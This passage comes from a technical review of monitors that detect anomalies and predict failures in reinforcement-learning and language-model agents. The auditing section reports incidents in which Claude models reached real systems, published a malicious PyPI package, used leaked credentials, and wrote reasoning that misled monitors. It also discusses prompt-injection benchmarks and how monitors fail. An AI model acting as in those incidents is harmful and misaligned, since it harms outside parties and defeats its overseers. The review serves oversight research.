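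In practice, errors at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated. A gust of wind or a difficult landing makes 20 steps in a row hard to predict, and 20 high scores then provide little more information than one. Pooling also delays the alarm, which usually isn't raised until most of the last 20 steps are faulty.

The same three researchers tested pooling in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their new detector adjusts each score for what is normal at that point in a run, then averages the last 20 adjusted scores. In tests with faults of medium severity, the averaging raised AUROC by 0.040 and the adjustment raised it by 0.009. Over six environments with ten policies each, the detector's average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the dynamics ensemble. Its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 0.128. At that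 rate, still only about 0.7% of alarms in the example above would be true.

The new detector also compares a model that predicts forwards with one that predicts backwards, but a version with only the forward model did about as well on AUROC and raised the alarm sooner. The researchers recommend that simpler version. The averages cover only the four faults whose severity they could control in all six environments (noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator). On the lander, the best detector for each of these had already scored at least 0.919. The comparison left out late readings and the fault tied to one action, so the gain from 0.874 to 0.958 is little evidence of improvement on the hard cases.

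Pooling can work with very simple statistics. Aljaafari and colleagues' detector, DEEDEE, uses only the average of each state variable's last ten values and how similar the latest value is to the others. In tests with noise that persists from step to step, it beat the dynamics ensemble in 23 of 24 comparisons, for example by 0.96 to 0.60 on the pole-balancing task with medium noise. The ensemble scored much higher than DEEDEE, 0.99 against 0.65, when the researchers added severe noise to a simulated arm's actions. However, they compared steps before and after each fault began in the same run, so drift in the scores may have inflated some of these numbers.

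### The gap between prediction and observation

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a threshold. They use an agent's own world model, DreamerV2, which describes each moment by a latent state. The model can estimate that state from the history of the run, from the current camera image, from both or from neither. The detector compares these estimates using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It treats a step as normal while

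KL(both, history) ≤ KL(both, neither) − KL(both, image)

The left side is the model's surprise, or how much the image changes the model's prediction from history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate with the image alone than with no information. For example, suppose the full estimate diverges by 0.5 from the estimate based on history alone, by 6 from the one based on neither history nor image, and by 2 from the one based on the image alone. The step passes because 0.5 is less than 6 − 2 = 4. If the world then changes so that history is misleading and the image is harder for the model to interpret, the divergences might be 5, 6 and 4. The detector then raises the alarm because 5 is greater than 6 − 4 = 2.

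Researchers trained agents in video games, simulated robots and small grid worlds, then changed something about each environment and recorded 300 runs per change. In unchanged environments, the detector's false-positive rate was at most 1%, compared with averages of 31% in the Atari games and 28% with the simulated robots for an older method with tuned settings. If the 1% applies to single steps, a run of 1,000 steps could contain ten false alarms.

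Detection delays varied widely. When the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway became invisible, the detector reacted at once. When a boxer in another game lost the use of one arm, the detector took 53 steps on average. When the damping in a four-legged robot's joints was altered, the detector took 90 to 113 steps, and its AUROC of about 0.51 was no better than guessing. Delays also depended on the world model. Replacing DreamerV2 with a transformer raised the average delays in Freeway from practically zero to between 3 and 13 steps.

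Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to cross a room from left to right through a door, then started it on the right and disabled its goal. The detector was supposed to notice the disabled goal, but it often reacted to the back of the door, which the agent had never needed to look at. The detector's accuracy was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 after the agent had trained from both sides. They point out that the alarm about the door is technically correct. An overseer looking for changes in the environment would consider it a false alarm, but an auditor could use it to learn where the agent has been.

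### What a detection guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues aim to guarantee that their detector catches a chosen share of abnormal transitions. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct the next state given the current one. The detector raises the alarm if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold. For a tolerance δ, they set the threshold so that a share δ of the errors on normal transitions fall below it, and they state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1−δ.

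Normal data alone can't support that claim. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors lie above the threshold. If abnormal transitions tend to produce errors at least as large, a single network will flag at least 95% of them too, but only because it flags nearly everything. Nothing in the calibration data shows that abnormal errors will be larger, and for late sensor readings or the propped-open door they may not be. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use several networks to reduce them. But an abnormal transition is then flagged only if its error exceeds the threshold in all five networks, which weakens the guarantee further.

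The new detector had a higher overall AUROC than the dynamics ensemble in all four simulated tasks. In each task the researchers ran 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physics, such as different gravity. The detector scored 0.807 against the ensemble's 0.648 for the lander, 0.875 against 0.799 for a four-legged robot, 0.765 against 0.706 for a pendulum and 0.759 against 0.691 for pole balancing. The ensemble's scores exclude state-based cases, which it is not designed to detect. For environment-based changes alone, the new detector's lead on the four-legged robot was smaller, at 0.814 against 0.799.

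Their definition of "abnormal" also includes outcomes that are simply random. It compares the next state with the average outcome, so a fall with a 20% chance may count as abnormal no matter how often the robot has fallen before.

### Predicting that a robot will fail

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which monitors robots that learned from human demonstrations and plan several actions at a time. FIPER requires two signs of trouble before it raises the alarm, because an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure.

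FIPER raises the alarm when two scores, each added up over a recent window, both exceed their thresholds. The first score measures how unfamiliar an observation is by applying random network distillation to the policy's own encoding of the camera images. The second measures how uncertain the policy is by sampling many possible plans from it and calculating how scattered they are. FIPER uses entropy instead of variance for this second score, because a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right can have two very different plans with little uncertainty about either.

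The researchers calibrated the thresholds on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. For two of their three ways of setting thresholds, they prove that the chance of a false alarm during a new successful run from the same source is at most a chosen δ. They state that this guarantee does not cover failures, because they have no failure data.

On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, was 0.78. For the failures it caught, it raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum run length. At these rates, if one run in 100 failed, fewer than 3% of alarms would be true. These results use the third kind of threshold, which the proof does not cover. With one of the thresholds the proof does cover, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs,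 caught 72% of failures and raised the alarm after 47% of the maximum run length.

Even 16% is higher than expected from the proof, since the researchers set δ between 1% and 10%. This is probably partly because some of the successful test runs took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, while all the calibration runs were ordinary. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window lengths and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks.

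The experiments give good reason to pool scores over a limited time. Scores from single steps led to false alarms on most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run improved accuracy but delayed the alarm, and Römer and colleagues found that it worked largely because failed runs last longer.

### What an occupancy model might add

The detectors above rely on one-step predictions, recent readings or encodings of the present situation, and none uses an occupancy model. SMARLA comes closest, because its input is a list of the groups of states that the agent has visited so far in the run. In a simulated driving task, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions. Recording how many times the agent had visited each group, rather than only whether it had visited it, improved predictions later in the run but also caused more false alarms. A record of visits can therefore help to predict danger,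 but Zolfagharian and colleagues had to train SMARLA on labelled examples of unsafe runs.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested a score for how unusual each state–action pair is, based on the average and spread of normal pairs. The score alone had an average AUROC of 0.862. Adding it to the main detector changed the average from 0.958 to 0.957, although it helped in one environment. This is weak evidence against occupancy models, because the score doesn't predict future states and models the normal pairs as a single Gaussian.

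An occupancy model could in principle detect small errors that accumulate. Suppose the delivery robot's position varies randomly by 1 centimetre per step, and a worn wheel also pushes it 0.2 centimetres to the left each time. A single step reveals almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.56. After 100 steps the robot is on average 20 centimetres off course, while the random variation has grown to only 10 centimetres. Comparing its position with a forecast made 100 steps earlier would then give an AUROC of 0.92. However, adding up the signed errors of a one-step model works exactly as well in this example.

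The occupancy model would have an advantage only if its long-range forecasts captured something that the sum of one-step errors misses, such as how the policy normally steers back on course. It would also be slow to confirm a fault, because at γ = 0.99 it typically forecasts a state about 100 steps ahead, and the monitor has to wait about that long to compare the forecast with what happened. Since the model's samples have no time stamp, the monitor would also need a separate model of timing to treat a late arrival as a warning sign.

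An occupancy model may be more useful for warning of a hazard before the agent reaches it. Researchers could test this by adding one to a benchmark with live faults and comparing it with a pooled one-step detector at the same false-alarm rate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

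## What can be used for language-model agents?

A short list of numbers describes the delivery robot's state, so a model can learn to generate its future states. No such list exists for an agent built on a language model, such as one that writes software or operates a web browser. The agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far, the files on its computer, the websites it can reach and the condition of other people's systems. Its overseer can't see most of this, and there is no standard occupancy model for such states.

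Using the raw text as the state doesn't work either. Almost no two transcripts (the full logs of what an agent read, wrote and did) are identical, so nearly every transcript would count as a state seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next state is new would be close to 100%, whatever the agent did. Similar wording also doesn't imply a similar situation, since a command to delete a test database may differ by one word from a command to delete the live one.

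### Choosing an abstraction

All the substitutes therefore need an *abstraction*, a rule that replaces the full situation with a simpler description. Suppose the overseer of a coding agent checks after every action whether the agent can reach the public internet, whether it is working on a system outside its assignment, and whether it holds a password nobody gave it. The three yes-or-no answers define 2³ = 8 states. With so few states, a table of transition probabilities can replace the generative model, and the overseer can calculate the hitting probability of a hazard directly.

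Three questions leave out so much that an agent reading a customer database could be in the same state as one deleting it. More questions would distinguish the two, but twenty yes-or-no questions give about a million states, and even a large record would contain few examples of most of them.

The description also has to include any past events that affect the agent's future. Suppose one agent read a web page fifty steps ago that contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and another didn't. The three questions may have the same answers for both agents now, even though their futures differ. A fourth question, whether the agent has ever read text from an untrusted source, would distinguish them, but only if someone thinks to include it.

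### Searching past records

An audit can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents of unauthorised access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the search was meant to cover cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its model Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company used AI agents to do the searching, and they missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those transcripts, from a January 2026 test of an early Claude Opus 4.6, contained a fourth incident.

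The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of helper agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

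Analysing the other transcripts could not have revealed the missing batch. An estimate of unseen probability applies to new runs from the same source, and this batch was outside the set that the company searched. The agents' instructions did not help to find it either, because in all four incidents they said there was no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An auditor should therefore check the list of transcripts against a separate source, such as network logs from the machines that ran the tests.

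The wider search also has limits. It found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. The initial scan also checked transcripts only for signs of internet access. If an agent had damaged files on its own machine without going online, the scan might not have passed its transcript to the second stage.

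Other organisations have begun similar work. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

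An auditor may have access to evidence that the public can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different question. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR has also published a proposal to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

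### What the agent said it believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the model. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. In September, the company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

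The more serious of these cases involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Anthropic tested the model's explanation by restarting it from points in the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

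In another test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual tool outputs from the incident without the rest of the transcript. They were much more likely to interpret these outputs as coming from a real system than the model had been at the time.

An auditor who records whether the agent is in a simulation as part of the state should therefore determine this from the tool outputs, not from the agent's comments on them. Such comments can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents.

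### Rerunning the agent

Restarting an agent from a recorded point is the closest available equivalent to sampling from an occupancy model, since both start from a known situation and generate possible futures. The auditor doesn't have to learn the agent's policy, because they can run the agent itself.

Reruns can reveal that a record makes an agent look safer than it is. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, realised they were real and stopped its attack. In most reruns, it continued. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have seen an agent that corrected itself, but that was probably luck.

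Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures estimate the hitting probability for one scenario and may not carry over to real systems. In a reproduction of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

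Finding a rare hazard through reruns takes a long time. Each run in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Catching a hazard with a probability of 0.001 takes roughly 3,000 samples, which would require at least 30,000 hours if every rerun started from the beginning. Starting reruns from a later point takes less time but covers fewer possible futures. The auditor also needs a convincing substitute for every outside system the agent might contact, because the auditor can't reset real systems such as PyPI after each run.

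### Predicates and a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* avoids repeated reruns by learning a small model of the agent's behaviour in advance. The model's states consist of *predicates*, statements about the situation that are either true or false. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than the limit.

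The method records many runs, converts each moment into a combination of predicates, and counts the transitions between these combinations. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times. The estimated probability of this transition is therefore 31/184, or 16.85%.

From these probabilities, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. Suppose that once the stove is on, the agent turns it off and finishes safely 60% of the time, and otherwise leaves the kitchen. Once away, it returns in time in 75% of cases and stays away too long in 25%. If u is the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and w is the chance when the agent is away, then

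u = 0.4w  and  w = 0.25 + 0.75u

The solution is u = 0.14 and w = 0.36, so the chance of staying safe is 0.86 in the kitchen and 0.64 outside it. The monitor raises an alarm when this chance falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, the alarm is raised as soon as the stove is on. With θ = 0.7, it is raised when the agent leaves the kitchen, and with θ = 0.5, there is no alarm before the violation.

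A transition missing from the record would normally have an estimated probability of zero. To avoid this, *ProbGuard* uses *smoothing*, which adds one imaginary example of every transition that the designers consider possible:

P(next state j | state i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from i to j, nᵢ is the total number from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. The delivery robot made ten lucky trips through the corridor, where the possible next states are the bay and the stairs, so the estimated probability of the stairs is 1/12, or 8.3%. The true figure is 20%, but 8.3% is a much better warning than zero. The estimate depends on a person having listed the stairs as a possible next state.

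### How well *ProbGuard* worked

The longest warnings come from tests on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The researchers included it to show that the monitor doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions. They learned a chain from 30 runs for each of seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and tested for false alarms on separate safe drives. The table summarises the average warning times for the seven scenarios.

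| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives | Shortest warning | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s |

At θ = 0.3, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The 15.84-second warning was for a rule that gives the car ten seconds to stop for a yellow light. The car violates the rule only when the ten seconds are over, so most of the warning time fell after the rule had begun to apply. The 38.66-second warning is of little use because every safe drive also set off the alarm at the threshold that produced it.

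For language models, the researchers tested a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the alarm sounded, the system either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions. The warning stated the safety rule, the current state and the transition that created the risk, and the agent could then choose a different action.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
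|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With warnings, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. When the agent was stopped at θ = 0.3 instead, it completed a similar number of tasks but showed twice as much unsafe behaviour as it did with warnings. Stopping it at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour, mainly because the agent then finished only about one task in ten.

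*ProbGuard*'s statistical guarantee doesn't cover these results. The researchers calculate that each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, but the experiments used 30. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs, but only without smoothing. The car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, and transitions are so rare that the guarantee for a smoothed chain would require an impractical amount of data. Without smoothing, a danger that never occurred in the record again has a probability of zero.

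Even with enough runs, the guarantee would only limit errors from having too little data. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current predicates. A badly chosen set of predicates can give a precise estimate of the wrong probability, and *ProbGuard* lists this among its main limitations. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, designers who trusted the instructions might not have included a predicate for internet access.

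### Forecasts in words

A language model can also forecast consequences without a fixed list of states. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) introduced this approach for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent setting up a programming project changes the version of Python used by the whole computer. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that relies on the old version.

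Before each action, a second language model acts as the world model. It receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven previous steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, and lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

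Like an occupancy model, SafePred forecasts the future without simulating each step in between. Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere. But SafePred's forecast is a single description of the future, not a distribution. If an action has a 20% chance of causing harm, the description might not mention it, and an auditor has no probabilities to add up. The auditor could repeat the forecast many times and count how often the harm appears, but would have to check that frequency against real outcomes before treating it as a probability.

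In the main experiments, GPT-4o operated the computer and Qwen3-Max made the forecasts. The OS-Harm benchmark covers both attacks and the agent's own mistakes, while WASP tests whether instructions hidden in web pages can mislead the agent. The table compares SafePred to no protection, a general safety reminder, and HarmonyGuard, an existing system that judges only the current situation. A language model judged whether the agent complied with the safety policies.

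| Protection | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: succeeded | WASP: complied | WASP: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General reminder | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best results on every measure, improving both success and safety. However, its compliance was only slightly higher than that of the better alternative on each benchmark. Judging by the percentages, OS-Harm has 100 tasks and WASP has 84, so the difference is four tasks on each.

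The results are weaker evidence that SafePred can foresee delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and judging by the percentages, only 44 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of these tasks without protection and in all 44 with SafePred, but it also complied in all 44 with the general reminder.

Chen and colleagues report a 35.0% success rate with SafePred on the long-term tasks, which is the same as its overall rate and isn't a possible percentage of 44 tasks. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total gives 11 successes out of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 without protection. Their test of removing the long-term forecast also relies on the 35.0% figure, comparing it with a 22.7% success rate on the long-term tasks without the forecast. If the correct rate is 25%, the forecast's benefit nearly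 disappears.

When Chen and colleagues had the systems label individual recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Predicting the future therefore added little to the accuracy of these labels. SafePred's larger gains in task success probably come more from the feedback and revised plans it gives the agent.

### More prediction doesn't always make agents safer

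Zhao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested this kind of protection more closely in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using forecasts modelled on SafePred's. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could request a forecast whenever they chose, and agents whose actions were checked against a forecast and blocked if the forecast showed too much risk. A blocked agent had to propose a different action.

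Four language models acted as agents in two simulated settings. For office-style computer tasks, the table gives a safety score from 0 to 100. For the household setting, it gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Computer: none | Computer: optional | Computer: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
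| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

On the computer tasks, optional forecasts reduced the safety score for two of the four agents, while enforced forecasts raised it for all four. Enforcement lowered task completion by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, and had little effect on task completion for the other two. On the household tasks, enforcement helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash. It also increased the amount of text the models processed per task to 6.31 times the original on the computer tasks and 3.15 times on the household tasks.

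Some of the differences in the household scores may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in that setting, yet it scored 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Either having the tool available affected its behaviour or scores can vary that much between repeated tests. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 12.6 points is less likely to be chance than the small declines for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6-Terra.

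Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' forecasts against recorded runs, asking about risks up to six actions ahead on the computer tasks and three on the household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 10% of actions are risky, a model that detects only 30% of them and raises no false alarms is still 93% accurate.

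The most revealing experiment replaced the forecasts with useless or false ones. With Qwen3.5-27B on the computer tasks and enforcement switched on, the results were:

| What the agent received | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast with its meaning reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

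Irrelevant text and reversed forecasts both produced a higher safety score than real forecasts. With reversed forecasts, the agent completed very little, so it had fewer opportunities to do harm. Real forecasts had some value because they preserved much more of the agent's useful work. But a higher safety score alone doesn't show that a forecast was accurate, or even that the agent used it.

The last row suggests that these systems need more than better prediction. Trying the action in a separate copy of the environment shows its actual immediate result, yet this did no better than an ordinary forecast. Some violations still happened later in the run, after steps that had passed the check.

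*ProbGuard*'s household results need a similar control, since its warnings also interrupt the agent and make it reconsider. Researchers could issue equally frequent warnings at random moments and see how much of the 65.37% reduction remains. For an auditor who only reads the forecasts, the agent's response to warnings matters less than how many risky actions the forecasts miss, especially several steps ahead.

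## Can an agent's own model be trusted as evidence about the agent?

An agent's own occupancy model comes from the same training as the behaviour the auditor wants to check. This makes the model convenient and informative, but it may also share the agent's weaknesses.

If the developers already train an occupancy model for planning, an auditor only needs to query it. Otherwise, training one takes considerable extra time and compute. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on text games alongside a world model that learned from the agent's own moves. For about the same amount of play, each round of training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary training and used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours.

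The agent's own model also learns from situations that an outside tester might not think to set up. A more disputed argument is that it contains information no outside observer has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the language-model version of this argument the *privileged access hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model interpreting itself can, with suitable prompting or training, use internal variables that nobody can reliably recover from its behaviour.

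### How well language models predict themselves

The standard test trains two models on identical data about one of them, then has both predict that model's behaviour. If that model has privileged access to itself, it should make better predictions than the other model. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a rival explanation by Song and colleagues, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. This could explain the advantage, since every model is most similar to itself, and Song and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage beyond the effect of similarity.

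In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a wide range of naturally occurring behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. A predictor reads the original transcript and judges whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training a model on its own behaviour improved its predictions considerably, but only to about the level of a stronger model that had read the transcript without such training.

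*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more favourable result. Researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices using random weights for factors such as price. The weights the models later reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from models without this training showed almost no correlation. However, the models may have stored a fact about themselves during fine-tuning instead of observing how they decide.

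The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an agent's own model contains information about the agent that outside observers lack. Anthropic similarly concluded that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said it believed.

### Information that the encoder discards

An occupancy model that shares the agent's encoder can't capture a distinction the encoder has dropped. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, demonstrated this loss with small synthetic images. A patch in the corner of each image changed at random, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the action that matched it. Four types of encoder trained without rewards, mainly to predict their own next encoding, lost the patch because it was unpredictable and training treated it as noise. A simple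 classifier identified the patch from their encodings with 51–52% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%.

An encoder that also learned to predict rewards kept the patch perfectly but dropped similar patches that had no effect on reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that irrelevance to reward is no evidence that a feature is irrelevant to safety.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested the problem in a simulated maze. A ball had to avoid the walls and a block that was visible only in the camera images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. They compared safety filters built on three encodings and set each filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions:

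| Encoding used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels added | 10% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

With the planner's own encoding, the filter accepted only 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would have missed the filter's failure to detect the block. The separate encoder's advantage may not come entirely from its training, because it also had a different architecture. The comparison covers only one maze.

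To address the encoder problem, an auditor can keep the raw observations and train a second encoder on them, but that encoder can't recover anything the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter with only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera never failed.

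They also offer a test that an auditor could use. The auditor trains a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to read safety labels from an encoding, then measures how much of the uncertainty about the label the probe removes. The probe removed 22% of the uncertainty for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared. Its accuracy was much less revealing, at 87% and 97%, because most moments were safe.

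The probe tests only whether an encoding shows a danger that is already present, so a model can pass it and still fail to predict the danger. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera encoding identified spills almost perfectly once they had happened, but for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had predicted a chance below 20%.

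### A model that is out of date

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a world model stops learning while its agent continues. Their agent played ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks. The frozen model's share of exactly correct predictions fell from 81% to 68% over training, while models that kept learning stayed at 84–86%. The frozen model also identified only about half of the moves that would end an episode, compared with 73–75% for the others. This gap was already present in the first quarter of the comparison, so it can't all be due to the model gradually becoming outdated. Only one run used a frozen model, and its agent visited different states from the agents in the other runs.

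An occupancy model should go out of date faster, because its forecasts depend on the policy as well as the environment. Suppose the building stays the same, but an update makes the delivery robot leave the bay after one step and stay in the forklift yard. At γ = 0.9, the bay's true occupancy mass after *left* drops from 1 to 0.10, while the old model still gives 1.

Retraining the model after every policy update may not make it more useful, even if its prediction error falls. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), continued learning reduced a world model's error on newly collected data in a simulated reaching task from about 1.1 to 0.63. But the agent's success rate fell by 6.8 points in one experiment and 4.0 in a repeat with an earlier saved version of the model, and rose by 2.4 and 0.3 with a later version.

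Retraining also makes audits harder to compare. If the forecast risk drops after an update, the policy may have become safer, or only the model may have changed. An auditor could train the model several times for the same policy to measure how much forecasts vary from retraining alone.

Some evidence suggests that language models' descriptions of themselves can stay accurate as the models change, even without new labels. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain whether removing part of a prompt would change their answer, using labels from an earlier version of each model. Training also changed the models' behaviour. Where the old labels no longer fitted, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in three tasks. This required a penalty during training for departing from the original behaviour. Without it, the explanations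 fitted the old behaviour better than the new. So the method is least reliable after a large change, when an auditor most needs it.

### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful when its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a policy mishandles 5% of dangerous situations and the audit model misses 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail in 0.5% of dangerous situations. If the model misses every situation that the policy mishandles, both fail in 5%.

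Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can't tell certain situations apart. In their example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances represents a real street the same way whether or not an ambulance is there, and drives on in both cases. They call a state, as the agent represents it, a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations it represents that way. One bad outcome therefore proves a blind spot, but good outcomes can't rule one out, however many there are. A novelty score may miss the blind spot, because the state looks familiar to the agent.

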